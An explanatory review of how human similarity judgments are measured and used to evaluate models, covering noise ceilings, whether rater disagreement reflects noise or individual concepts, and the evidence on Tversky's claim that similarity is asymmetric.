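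*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) measured both human performance and the ceiling for voices. It collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 people, who heard pairs of recordings and said whether the speaker was the same. The best of 11 speech models agreed with the majority on 79% of the pairs, while the average listener agreed with the majority of the other listeners on 73%. By this measure, the model beat 72% of the listeners, but it explained only 61% of the reliable variance in the share of people who answered "same". Because one listener's answers contain noise that a model's don't, a model can beat most individuals and still miss much of what they have in common.

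### Upper and lower ceilings

Many studies correlate a model with each person's judgments separately, then average the correlations. A perfect model would score √*r̄* on this measure, or 0.55 in the example with 20 raters. The ceiling of 0.95 for the same data applies to studies that average the judgments first.

Researchers don't know the true scores, so they usually estimate this ceiling from above and below. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, did this for judgments of how different two faces look. They correlated each person's ranking with the group's average ranking to get the upper estimate, then left that person out of the average to get the lower one.

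The upper ceiling is too high because the average used to predict each person includes that person's own errors. The lower ceiling is too low because the average of the remaining people is still a noisy estimate of the true scores, so a perfect model would predict the left-out person better. With 20 raters who correlate at 0.30, the two ceilings are about 0.58 and 0.52, on either side of the correct 0.55. With only four such raters, they are 0.69 and 0.41, a range too wide to be very useful.

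The bias is easiest to see when the data are pure noise. Each person's ratings are then unrelated to everyone else's, but they still make up 1/*n* of the group average and correlate with it at 1/√*n*. Tan and Deng (2026), in *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment*, checked this on brain recordings from 61 people. Before a picture appeared, when the recordings could hold no information about it, the upper ceiling averaged 0.128, as the formula predicts, and the lower ceiling was zero. Pure noise would give an upper ceiling of about 0.29 with 12 people and about 0.35 with eight. Tan and Deng therefore compare models with the lower ceiling only.

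Leaving a person out doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. In the experiment that Tan and Deng analysed, every participant saw the same pictures in the same two blocks, so anything that changed between the blocks made the recordings agree. Before they corrected for this, the lower ceiling was 0.281, and a table that recorded only which block each picture belonged to reached 78% of it. After the correction, the ceiling fell to 0.193 and the table's score fell to about zero. Similarity judgments could have the same problem if, for example, everyone rates the pairs in the same order. Shuffling the order for each person is an easy precaution.

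### Recent ceilings for voices, images and faces

For VIPBench, Tang and Groh split their listeners in half 100 times and found a corrected reliability of 0.705, which gives a ceiling of 0.84. The best model correlated with the share of "same" answers at 0.656. *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) used ratings of how authentic AI-generated images look, a simpler judgment about one image at a time. The 25 raters had a split-half correlation of 0.50, which gives a corrected reliability of 0.67 and a ceiling of 0.82. The best single model correlated with the ratings at 0.63.

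The two studies' results are closer than their reported percentages suggest. Tang and Groh's best model reaches 61% of the ceiling as a ratio of squared correlations, while several of Re Depaolini and Hasson's models reach about 80% as a ratio of plain correlations. On the squared measure, a correlation of 0.63 explains about 59% of the reliable variance in the authenticity ratings, almost the same as the result for voices. Tan and Deng report both ratios. Their best model reached 51% of the lower ceiling, which corresponds to only about a fifth of the reliable variance in the brain recordings.

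Re Depaolini and Hasson also lower the ceiling for models that are themselves unstable. They trained each model ten times from different random starts and measured how well the ten sets of predictions correlated. The highest score they expect from a single trained copy is

$$r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{r_{\text{human}}\cdot r_{\text{model}}}$$

where *r*_human is the reliability of the average rating and *r*_model is the average correlation between copies. This gives ceilings between 0.74 and 0.78 instead of 0.82. The adjustment is reasonable for judging a type of model in general. It is too generous for anyone who wants to use one trained copy in place of human raters, since an erratic model gets a lower ceiling and so appears closer to it.

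The ceiling also depends on which items the researchers chose. VIPBench includes 100 pairs cut from a single recording. Listeners answered "same" 91% of the time on these pairs, but the reliability was only 0.59, with about 37 judgments per pair. Nearly all the pairs had similar scores, so there were few real differences for two groups of listeners to agree about. The same should happen with similarity ratings. A set that mixes dogs with hammers will almost automatically produce high reliability, while a set of small brown birds may produce low reliability even if the raters are just as careful.

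The number of judgments can also make one kind of item look harder than another. In VIPBench, reliability was 0.87 for pairs of real recordings of one speaker and 0.58 for pairs of a real recording and an AI clone of the same speaker. But the real pairs had about 40 judgments each and the clone pairs only about 10. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts that reliability for the real pairs would fall to about 0.63 with 10 judgments each, so most of the difference comes from the amount of data.

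Guo and colleagues had 12 people judge each of 72 sets of face pairs, 864 people in all. None of their six models reached the ceiling, and the models fell further short on faces designed to make them disagree than on random faces. Guo and colleagues note that very different models had approached the ceiling on random faces in earlier work. Reaching a ceiling therefore shows that a model predicts people's judgments on the items tested, but other models with different representations may predict them equally well.

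*What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues, 2026) compared models with eight people's arrangements of 100 photographs. The best models worked from written descriptions of the photographs, and some of them approached the lower ceiling. With so few people, that ceiling may be well below what a perfect model could score. For example, if different people's arrangements correlated at 0.30, the lower ceiling would be 0.47 and a perfect model would score 0.55.

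### Asking the same person twice

All these ceilings treat the differences between people as noise. Researchers have to ask the same person the same question again, and measure test-retest reliability, to find out how much of the disagreement is noise. If people contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, the disagreement is probably random. But people who repeat their own answers while differing from everyone else have stable differences that are lost in an average.

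Few of the large datasets allow this check. Kriegeskorte and Mur found high correlations between sessions, but these were for a group of four people judging simple shapes, so they are a poor guide to how consistently one person judges everyday objects. Guo and colleagues had each participant complete every trial twice, but they averaged the two answers before comparing them with the models. Averaging makes each person's ranking more reliable and raises the ceiling.

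No listener in VIPBench judged the same pair twice, so Tang and Groh estimated listeners' consistency from similar recordings. Some recordings were artificial blends of two speakers' voices, and some of these blends had a counterpart made in the same proportions from different source recordings. In 6,332 cases, one listener had judged both blends, and the two answers agreed 66% of the time, whereas two different listeners would have agreed 58% of the time. The difference is small and uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1 to 19 percentage points, and some of the inconsistency may come from real differences between the blends.

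The listeners also differed in how readily they answered "same". Tang and Groh measured this tendency separately in two halves of each person's trials, and the two measurements correlated at 0.72 across the 393 listeners with at least 30 trials. So part of the disagreement comes from stable answering habits and doesn't necessarily mean that the listeners heard the voices differently. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, annotators agreed with themselves more than with each other in every dataset but one, which had many poor-quality labels. Sentiment is a different judgment from similarity, but in both studies at least some of the variation that a noise ceiling treats as error is consistent within a person.

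## Is disagreement noise, or do people have different concepts?

The noise ceiling assumes that every pair of items has one true similarity and that people's ratings vary randomly around it. If so, two people should agree about as well as one person agrees with their own earlier ratings. Suppose instead that a person's ratings correlate at 0.70 with their own ratings from another day but at only 0.30 with someone else's. Then roughly 30% of the variance is shared by everyone, 40% is stable but personal, and 30% is noise. A model that makes the same predictions for everyone could correlate at most 0.55 with an individual's ratings, but a model fitted to that individual could reach 0.84.

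### Penguins, chickens and whales

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, looked for stable differences in how people judge ten animals and ten American politicians. They recruited 1,799 people online, half for animals and half for politicians. Each person got one target, such as a finch. For each of the 36 pairs of the other nine animals, they chose the one more similar to the target. Every question came up twice. Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

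People repeated their own answer 88% of the time. Marti and colleagues report that agreement between people averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% across concepts, and conclude that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. But if a share *p* of people choose one of two answers, two random people agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never below 50%. The 33% must therefore measure something other than simple agreement, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 88%.

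The clustering is better evidence. Marti and colleagues grouped people who gave similar answers to the 36 questions, using a statistical model that adds a cluster only if it makes the answers sufficiently easier to predict. They set the model's noise level so that two people in the same cluster would agree 88% of the time, as often as people agreed with themselves. With up to 100 people per concept, they found 5 to 13 clusters for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two randomly chosen people shared a cluster was 14–70% for animals and 13–33% for politicians.

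To estimate how many clusters the sample had missed, they borrowed a formula that ecologists use to count unseen species. Its simplest form is

$$\hat S = S_{\text{obs}} + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

where *S*_obs is the number of clusters found among *n* people, *f*₁ is the number of clusters with one member, and *f*₂ is the number with two. If 100 people form ten clusters, four with one member and two with two, the estimate is about 14. A refined version of the formula gave estimates of up to 50 clusters per concept in the population.

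These population estimates are unreliable because they depend heavily on the smallest clusters. The clustering used only each person's first answers, so someone who clicked carelessly could look like the only holder of a rare concept. The 88% also comes from repeats within one session, when people may remember their earlier answers. If they would be less consistent on another day, the model has probably counted some noise as extra clusters.

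A cluster also may not be a concept. Two people who know the same facts about penguins may still match them differently, one with the whale because both swim and the other with the chicken because both are birds. A second experiment partly addresses this by asking 1,000 people yes-or-no questions about attributes, which leave less room to choose what to compare. It found 6 to 11 clusters for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and not feathered, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have disagreed about what "graceful" means.

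Participants in the first experiment were mostly unaware of these differences. They expected about two-thirds of people to agree with them, whether the true share was close to zero or as high as 80%. A researcher working alone to label a model's feature could easily make the same mistake and assume that everyone would see the same likeness in the examples.

### What an average hides

Averaging ratings can create a pattern of similarity that no rater holds. Suppose half the raters judge the similarity of animals only by whether they are birds or mammals, and the other half only by whether they live on land or in water. Everyone gives 10 for a match and 0 otherwise.

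| Pair | Raters who go by kind | Raters who go by habitat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin and chicken | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Penguin and whale | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Penguin and horse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chicken and whale | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chicken and horse | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Whale and horse | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Each rater judges the animals by either kind or habitat, and so finds the penguin much more similar to the chicken or much more similar to the whale. When the ratings are averaged, the penguin is exactly as similar to one as to the other. A researcher could place the four animals at the corners of a square, with kind along one side and habitat along the other, and the distances would match the order of the averages perfectly. The researcher would naturally, but wrongly, conclude that each person combines the two attributes.

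The noise ceiling doesn't reveal the problem. With 20 raters in each group, the average rating has a reliability of 0.92, so the ceiling is 0.96. A model that reproduced the averages exactly would look perfect, but its correlation with each individual would be only 0.5.

Ashby, Maddox and Lee warned about this in 1994, in *On the Dangers of Averaging Across Subjects When Using Multidimensional Scaling*. Multidimensional scaling places items as points in a space so that more similar items are closer together. They found that this method often fits averaged data very well even when it fails to fit any individual's data, so a good fit to an average doesn't show how individuals judge. One remedy is to fit everyone's data together but let each person weight the dimensions differently. In the example, this would correctly give each rater a weight of zero on one attribute.

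The same doubt applies to the THINGS embedding, which pools choices from thousands of people. Its dimensions may describe what people attend to collectively but not how any one person judges similarity.

Real judgments also contain personal structure that averaging removes. Ansteeg, Leoné and Dijkstra (2022), in *Characterizing the semantic and form-based similarity spaces of the mental lexicon*, had 55 Dutch speakers arrange 70 nouns by meaning, by sound and by spelling, in separate sessions. Agreement was low between people, moderate within a person, and high between group averages. The averages left out a significant part of each person's own pattern.

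An average also depends on who takes part. Ansteeg and colleagues give the untested example that some Asian participants might readily group jellyfish with food, while most Europeans would not. *Avoiding Conflict*, a paper on how speakers coordinate, similarly points out that expertise can change what people know about the words in a domain. Marti and colleagues recruited only people in the United States and describe their sample as relatively homogeneous. A more varied sample might well have produced more clusters.

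### Disagreement in labeled data

Researchers who pay people to label text have argued about the same problem. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, asked workers which medical relation a sentence expressed between two terms. They all agreed about a sentence that calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They disagreed about a sentence that says people used DDT to control the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were scarce. The disagreement revealed that the second sentence was vague, since it only hints that antibiotics treat typhus. Experts were not always a better standard, because they sometimes marked a relation that they knew to be true but that the sentence didn't express.

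Aroyo and Welty propose "crowd truth", which keeps the counts of all the answers instead of only the most common one. In their experiments, the distribution of answers settled at about 15 to 20 workers per sentence. But they go too far in claiming that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative. Some questions about vague sentences have no single answer, but the question about the typhus treatment sentence had one.

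Adding more raters doesn't necessarily resolve the disagreement. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had 50 people rate each of 500 sentence pairs for how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. If disagreement were only noise, the answers for each pair should form a single bell curve. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether one curve or a mixture of several better predicted ten answers per pair that they had held back. One curve was enough for most pairs, but about 20% had a substantial second group of answers. For example, people differed over whether "swatting" has to be forceful.

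More context didn't reduce disagreement either. In a further experiment, the average variance of the ratings was 0.34 when people saw single words, 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with a whole paragraph. Some of the increase may come from the extra effort of reading a paragraph.

If a second group of answers reappears among new raters, it is not an accident of sampling. But it doesn't show that individuals hold stable views, because the same two groups would form if every rater wavered between two readings and picked one on the spot.

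*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) uses "human label variation" for plausible differences between people and "error" for slips such as lapses of attention. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) says researchers often overlook that the same data contains both. The distinction is sensible, but it doesn't provide a way to identify which answers are errors.

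### Asking the same people again

Asking the same people the same question again can help distinguish mistakes from stable views. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* used this test on voices, with participants rating 330 recordings in two sessions.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, build the distinction into a statistical model. A person's answer depends on how difficult the item is, on the person's lasting habits, such as strictness, and on passing conditions, such as tiredness. The model also allows each person to have their own true answer:

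$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

Here *μ*ⱼ is the shared interpretation of item *j*, and *δ*ᵢⱼ is person *i*'s stable departure from it. A single answer key is right for everyone only if these departures are negligible.

Chew and colleagues applied the model to 500 pairs of sentences that four people had labeled, with written reasons. Two months later, the same four people judged all the labels and reasons without knowing who had written them. Chew and colleagues first counted every departure from the consensus as an error. By this measure, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error, though this is partly circular because they used the labels to identify ambiguous items. They then counted only the labels that a person later rejected as their own mistakes. By this measure, the odds of an error were about a third lower for ambiguous items, so people tended to stand by their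 answers on the items they disagreed about.

Stable differences would produce this result. But four people is a very small sample, and it is easier to endorse an old answer shown with its reason than to give the same answer again from scratch. Chew and colleagues also caution that people may agree consistently because they share a shortcut or the same training.

A longer gap between sessions makes memory a less likely explanation for a person's consistency. In *Using genetic algorithms to uncover individual differences*, participants produced faces expressing four emotions on three occasions. Differences between people were larger than differences within a person, and whether the gap was 30 minutes or four to six weeks made no significant difference. But the effects were very small, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.05.

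Even a study that uses only clear examples needs to have people judge the same items more than once. In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) had one group of people adjust cartoon faces to look happy, sad or ambiguous, and another group rate them. Ambiguous faces caused the most disagreement about whether the emotion was positive or negative. But ratings of how happy a face looked varied more for the clearly happy faces than for the ambiguous ones. The raters didn't judge the same faces again, so some of this variation could be noise.

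### Scoring a model against all the answers

If the differences are real, a model should get credit for predicting them. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola et al., 2025) describes a competition with one task where a model predicts the distribution of people's answers and another where it predicts each individual annotator's answer.

One of the competition's datasets asks whether two questions are paraphrases, on a scale from −5 to 5. For "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?", four people answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. The mean is 1.25, which is not close to anyone's answer. The competition scores predictions on this scale by Wasserstein distance, the average distance the predicted answers would have to move to match the real ones, so lower is better. A model that puts all its probability on 1 scores 3.25, while one that puts half on −2 and half on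 5 scores 0.75. The second model scores better even though the two models' means, 1 and 1.5, are equally far from the human mean.

The same approach works for odd-one-out choices. Suppose 60% of people choose one item, 30% choose another and 10% choose the third. A model that gives those probabilities and a model that gives 98%, 1% and 1% both rank the same item first, so they get the same accuracy. Cross-entropy, which penalizes low probabilities for answers that people actually give, is 0.90 for the first model and 1.85 for the overconfident one.

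However, a separate distribution for each question doesn't show which answers came from the same people, so it can't distinguish two groups with firm views from raters who choose at random. Predicting each person's answers preserves that difference. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) takes a step toward this for content moderation. It scores a model's confidence against annotators' labels and finds the annotators whose pattern of scores is closest to the model's.

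### When one answer is enough

Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed annotation research from 2020 to 2025, call the habit of treating disagreement as noise the "consensus trap". But there is a good case for using a single answer in many evaluations. Plank accepts one for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether an image contains a bird, and there was a consensus on most of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's sentence pairs.

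Averages also require much less time from each participant. Izydorczyk and Bröder (2026), in *Food, mammals, & countries*, collected similarity ratings for 80 items in each of three domains. Each participant rated 158 of the 3,160 pairs in one domain, and each pair received about 26 to 33 ratings on average. The averages had reliabilities of 0.94 for foods, 0.97 for mammals and 0.87 for countries. At the pace of earlier studies, one person would need roughly four to eight hours to rate every pair in a domain once.

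Collecting a distribution of answers for each triplet is expensive, especially for large datasets. Most THINGS triplets were answered only once, so collecting 15 answers for each would take around 70 million choices instead of 4.7 million. With the original budget, researchers could cover only about 310,000 triplets this way. If the evaluation is meant to test structure that most people share, such as whether a model separates animals from tools, covering more triplets is probably a better use of the money.

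A small repeat study can help researchers tell whether disagreement is noise or a difference in concepts. For example, 20 people could rate the same 100 pairs on two days, which takes 4,000 ratings. If each person's ratings match their own from the other day no better than they match other people's, averaging loses little. If they match their own much better, the average is still a fair target for what people have in common, but researchers shouldn't use it to judge whether a model matches any particular person's concepts.

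## Are human similarity judgments asymmetric?

Cosine similarity gives a fox and a wolf the same score whichever animal comes first, and so does the embedding fitted to the THINGS choices. Anyone who scores these models against human judgments therefore assumes that those judgments are symmetric too. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that they are not, and papers on neural networks still cite his experiments as a reason to replace cosine similarity. But later work has not supported the result of his best-known experiment, on ratings of countries.

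### Three rules for a distance

Multidimensional scaling and similar methods treat dissimilarity as a distance. A distance *δ* has to satisfy three axioms for any items *a*, *b* and *c*:

$$\delta(a,b)\ge\delta(a,a)=0 \quad\text{(minimality)}$$

$$\delta(a,b)=\delta(b,a) \quad\text{(symmetry)}$$

$$\delta(a,b)+\delta(b,c)\ge\delta(a,c) \quad\text{(triangle inequality)}$$

Minimality means that every item is at distance zero from itself and no other item is closer. The triangle inequality means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route.

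Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, questioned all three axioms. He challenged minimality by pointing out that people recognize some identical pairs as "same" more often than others, and that in some experiments they identify an item as a different item more often than as itself. These findings count against minimality only if such errors measure similarity, and he called the axiom only "somewhat problematic".

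Tversky's example against the triangle inequality was that Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Ratings can't strictly refute this axiom, because a rating scale has no natural zero, so a researcher can add a constant to every rating. Suppose people rate the dissimilarities as 2 for Jamaica and Cuba, 3 for Cuba and Russia, and 9 for Jamaica and Russia. These ratings violate the axiom, since 2 + 3 is less than 9. Adding 4 to each gives 6, 7 and 13, which satisfy it, but 4 is larger than two of the three original ratings. Corter (1987), in *Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis*, notes that the constant may have to be large compared with the ratings, which makes the repair less believable.

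The usual measures of model similarity already break some of these rules. One minus cosine similarity violates the triangle inequality. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the distance between adjacent vectors is 0.29, but the distance between the first and last is 1. The dot product violates minimality, because (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with itself and 2 with (2, 0). But both measures are symmetric, so Tversky's case against symmetry applies to both.

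### The contrast model

In place of distance, Tversky proposed that people compare lists of attributes. (Tversky called these "features".) If *A* and *B* are the sets of attributes of items *a* and *b*, the similarity of *a* to *b* in this contrast model is

$$S(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A-B)-\beta f(B-A)$$

The first term covers the attributes that the items share, the second those that only *a* has, and the third those that only *b* has. The function *f* measures how salient a set of attributes is, which depends on factors such as intensity and familiarity. The weights *θ*, *α* and *β* are never negative and can change with the task.

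Tversky derived this formula from assumptions about how people order pairs by similarity. One assumption is that similarity rises when items gain a shared attribute or lose an unshared one. For example, if the attributes of block letters are their strokes, this assumption implies that E is more similar to F than to I. Tversky acknowledged that any test of the assumptions depends on which attributes the researcher lists. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a related complaint, that similarity means little until someone specifies in what respect things are similar.

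In the statement "*a* is like *b*", *a* is the subject and *b* the referent. Swapping them leaves the shared attributes unchanged and exchanges the other two sets, so

$$S(a,b)-S(b,a)=(\alpha-\beta)\,[\,f(B-A)-f(A-B)\,]$$

Similarity is asymmetric only if the weights *α* and *β* differ and one item's distinctive attributes are more salient than the other's. Tversky assumed that people focus on the subject of a comparison, which makes *α* larger than *β*. A less prominent item is then more similar to a prominent one than the other way round. For example, a toy train is quite similar to a real train, but a real train is less similar to a toy train because it has many attributes that the toy lacks.

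Suppose the shared attributes have a salience of 5, the toy's distinctive attributes 1 and the real train's 4, with *θ* = 1, *α* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.2. The two directions give

$$S(\text{toy},\text{real})=5-0.8(1)-0.2(4)=3.4$$

$$S(\text{real},\text{toy})=5-0.8(4)-0.2(1)=1.6$$

The question "How similar are the two trains to each other?" doesn't make either train the subject, so Tversky expected equal weights and no asymmetry. If both weights are 0.5, the answer is 2.5, halfway between the other two answers.

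### Countries, letters and Morse code

Tversky tested the prediction on 21 pairs of countries in which he expected Israeli students to find one country more prominent. When 69 students chose between two phrasings, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two other groups of 77 rated the similarity of each pair on a 20-point scale, with the countries in opposite orders for the two groups. Ratings were higher when the more prominent country was the referent, and the difference was statistically significant across the pairs (*t*(20) = 2.92).

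*Studies of Similarity* (Tversky and Gati, 1978), a fuller account of the same experiments, reports an average asymmetry of 0.42 points. North Korea's similarity to China averaged about 14.2 and China's to North Korea 13.1, but the asymmetry was reversed for Japan and the Philippines. Tversky and Gati called their effects "relatively small" and thought symmetry might be a good first approximation.

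They also reported asymmetries when two groups of 23 people rated how different the countries were, and in ratings of geometric figures. In a separate experiment, some people chose which of two pairs of countries was more similar, and others chose which was more different. About 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal as the more similar pair, and 70% chose the Germanys as the more different pair. If both judgments depended only on the distance between the countries in each pair, majorities wouldn't choose the same pair as both more similar and more different. The contrast model can explain both results if people give shared attributes more weight when they judge similarity than when they judge difference.

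Tversky also looked for evidence that didn't depend on ratings, by measuring how often people confused letters. In an experiment he ran with Yoav Cohen, 32 people saw two block letters in quick succession on a noisy background and pressed a key for "same" or "different". They knew one of the letters, the standard, in advance. Some letters contain others, as E contains F. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained the other letter, and 12.4% when the other letter contained the standard.

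Tversky also reanalysed data from 598 people who had heard pairs of Morse code signals and said whether the two were the same. Of the 555 pairs of signals with different lengths, 336 drew more wrong "same" answers when the shorter signal came first, 181 drew more when the longer signal came first, and 38 drew equal numbers in both orders. The average difference was 3.3 percentage points, and it was 5.9 points in a later experiment with similar signals.

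The Morse code data show that order matters, but they are weak evidence for the contrast model because the task did not establish which signal was the subject of the comparison. Tversky assumed that longer signals are more prominent, and inferred from the results themselves that people compare the first signal with the second. If the asymmetry had gone the other way, he would have concluded by the same reasoning that people compare the second signal with the first.

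### Attempts to repeat the rating results

Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, tried to extend Tversky's findings but could not reproduce them. In their first experiment, 84 students rated pairs of animals and countries on a 9-point scale, half of them in each direction. The average differences ranged from 0.09 points in the predicted direction to 0.04 in the other. Five of the country pairs came from Tversky's list, and these showed no asymmetry either. Aguilar and Medin also found no asymmetry when they specified the basis for comparison, as in "How similar is North Korea to China with respect to size?"

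In a second experiment, 261 students rated the similarity or difference of 30 varied pairs, such as a brain and a computer. Again there was no systematic asymmetry. The idea of prominence also proved less clear than it had seemed. In Tversky's data, the country that people called more prominent was almost always the one they preferred as the referent. In this experiment, prominence and preference barely agreed. For example, 86% called a kangaroo more prominent than a rabbit, but only 35% preferred "a rabbit is similar to a kangaroo" to the reverse.

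An asymmetry appeared only when each person rated both directions, one immediately after the other, on 12 pairs chosen because the measures of prominence agreed. The average rating was 4.22 when the prominent item was the referent and 3.97 when it was the subject. Bowdle and Medin (2001), in *Reference-point Reasoning and Comparison Asymmetries*, found a larger difference, 11.02 against 9.84 on a 20-point scale, when 20 people rated 32 pairs both ways. Asking both questions makes people notice the direction, as Aguilar and Medin intended. But it may also suggest that the researcher expects two different answers, so an asymmetry is hardest to interpret in this design.

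*Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), which repeated 28 published findings with samples from 36 countries and territories, included a much larger test of the country pairs. In this test, 3,549 people rated similarity. The researchers subtracted each person's average rating with the prominent country first from their average with it second. The effect size *d*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, was 0.01 (95% interval −0.02 to 0.04). Compared pair by pair, the average rating was 9.42 with the less prominent country first and 9.43 with it second, a negligible difference in the opposite direction from Tversky's (*d* = −0.04, interval −0.35 to 0.26). Another 3,582 people rated how different the countries were, and their ratings showed no reliable asymmetry either.

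*Many Labs 2* reports the original effect as 0.48. Applying the same calculation used for the new result to Tversky's *t* value gives about 0.24, still six times the upper limit of the new interval. The two versions of the questionnaire produced average ratings of about 8.8 and 10.1, regardless of which country came first. This procedural difference shifted ratings about three times as far as the effect Tversky reported.

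FORRT's *Studies of Similarity*, the entry on the original study in an online atlas of replications, lists this one attempt and records it as failed. A defender of the contrast model could reply that countries that were prominent to Israeli students in the 1970s may not be prominent to people elsewhere four decades later. That could explain the result for the country pairs, but not the result of Aguilar and Medin's first experiment, in which people on the same campus had agreed about which animals and countries were bigger.

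### Confusions and word associations

Confusions are better evidence of asymmetry than ratings. Failures to reproduce the rating results don't count against the confusion evidence, because the tasks are so different, and the Morse code asymmetry appeared in two separate experiments. It is unclear whether similarity causes the asymmetry in confusions.

The traditional alternative explanation is response bias, a tendency to give some answers more than others. If people shown a blurred letter tend to guess E, they will call F "E" more often than they call E "F", even if F is as similar to E as E is to F. Tversky's letter experiment avoided this by having people answer only "same" or "different". However, each block of trials used a single standard, and people may have been readier to answer "same" throughout the blocks with a complex standard such as E, which would produce the same asymmetry.

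Word associations are also asymmetric. People shown "leopard" say "tiger" more often than people shown "tiger" say "leopard". "Tiger" is the more common word and comes to mind more easily, which is another response bias. But even without bias, symmetric similarities can produce asymmetric responses, because how often people give an answer also depends on how similar the other possible answers are. Suppose people choose responses in proportion to similarity, and that leopard and tiger have a similarity of 4 in both directions. If the similarities of all possible responses to "leopard" add up to 8, people answer "tiger" 4/8, or 50%, of the time. If "tiger" has more close neighbours and its total is 20, people answer "leopard" 4/20, or 20%, of the time.

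The psychologist Carol Krumhansl made neighbours part of similarity itself. In her distance-density model, the dissimilarity of *a* to *b* is

$$d'(a,b)=d(a,b)+u\,D(a)+v\,D(b)$$

where *d* is an ordinary distance, *D* measures how crowded the space is around an item, and *u* and *v* are weights. For example, suppose the distance is 3, the density is 4 around *a* and 1 around *b*, *u* is 0.3 and *v* is 0.1. Then *a* differs from *b* by 4.3, but *b* differs from *a* by only 3.7. The distance underneath is symmetric, so a model of this kind can keep its map of points and still produce asymmetric judgments. It also allows some items to be more similar to themselves than others are, which was Tversky's objection to minimality.

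Krumhansl supported the model by reanalysing existing data, including the Morse code confusions. Corter, whose doctoral adviser was Tversky, objected that many of these analyses estimated density from the same confusions that density was supposed to explain. Density was also hard to separate from other qualities, and in one data set on digits it correlated at 0.77 with the number of shared attributes. In one analysis of letters, the asymmetries were the opposite of what the model predicted.

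Corter therefore varied density directly. In one experiment, 51 students rated the similarity of ellipses. All of them saw the same nine ellipses, plus three near-copies of one target ellipse for half the students and of a different target for the rest. If crowding increases dissimilarity, each target should have looked less like the other ellipses when its near-copies were present, but it did not. Density had no effect in three rating experiments and two experiments in which people answered "same" or "different". It had an effect only when people had to identify a single letter. Corter concluded that density affects the choice among responses, as in the leopard example, and is not an important cause of similarity.

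### Does the sentence create the direction?

People's preference for "North Korea is similar to China" over the reverse is also real, but it may have more to do with sentence structure than with similarity. *Similar, and similar concepts*, a 1996 paper by Lila Gleitman and colleagues, reports five experiments on words like "match" and finds the same apparent asymmetry for 20 words that seem symmetrical, including "equal" and "identical". If *x* equals *y*, then *y* equals *x*, so the asymmetry can't come from equality itself. The paper attributes it to grammar, because the subject of a sentence is the thing under discussion and what follows serves as a fixed landmark. People interpret sentences this way even when the nouns are nonsense words, which have no known attributes to compare.

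Bowdle and Medin found that people prefer to put the better-known item second, whether the statement uses "similar to" or "different from". This conflicts with the contrast model's explanation, that people prefer whichever order makes the statement truest. Under that explanation, China differs from North Korea more than North Korea differs from China, so people who prefer "North Korea is similar to China" should also prefer "China is different from North Korea". On a 6-point scale with a midpoint of 3.5, the preference for putting the better-known item second averaged 4.77 for "similar to" and 4.03 for "different from".

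Bowdle and Medin propose that well-known items act as reference points. People use a horse to understand a zebra, and the comparison makes the zebra seem more horse-like. This also explains any difference in ratings between the two directions. One result seems to favour their account. People who rated how similar two items were to each other gave an average of 11.42, close to the higher of the two directional averages. Bowdle and Medin say the contrast model can't explain this. That claim is too strong, because the model leaves the weights free. In the example of the two trains, setting both weights to 0.2 gives a similarity of 4, which is higher than in either direction. The more serious problem is that a model with three adjustable weights can fit so many results after the fact.

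Order can also change a rating by changing what people compare. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017) asked people to rate how similar the relation in one pair of words was to the relation in another, with about 50 ratings in each order. After "hairdresser : comb", a person may read "pitcher : baseball" as another case of someone handling an object. Someone who starts with the pitcher may think of a role in a sport, which doesn't fit the hairdresser. Ratings of some comparisons changed significantly with the order. The experiment was designed to find such cases, so it doesn't show how common they are, but it is plausible that ambiguous items produce them.

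### Consequences for cosine similarity

Treating ordinary similarity ratings as symmetric loses very little information, even if Tversky's original figures are right. The average ratings of the 21 country pairs ranged from 3.4 for the Soviet Union and Israel to 17.0 for the United States and Canada, with a standard deviation of about 4. A shift of 0.42 points between directions accounts for about 0.3% of the variance. If the true shift is as close to zero as the larger sample suggests, assuming symmetry loses almost no information.

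Many of the tasks used to evaluate models, such as picking the odd one out or rating how alike two pictures are, also have no subject or referent, so the contrast model predicts symmetry in them. It could predict an asymmetry in tasks with an anchor, such as Roads and Love's. Researchers can check for one by making each item the anchor equally often.

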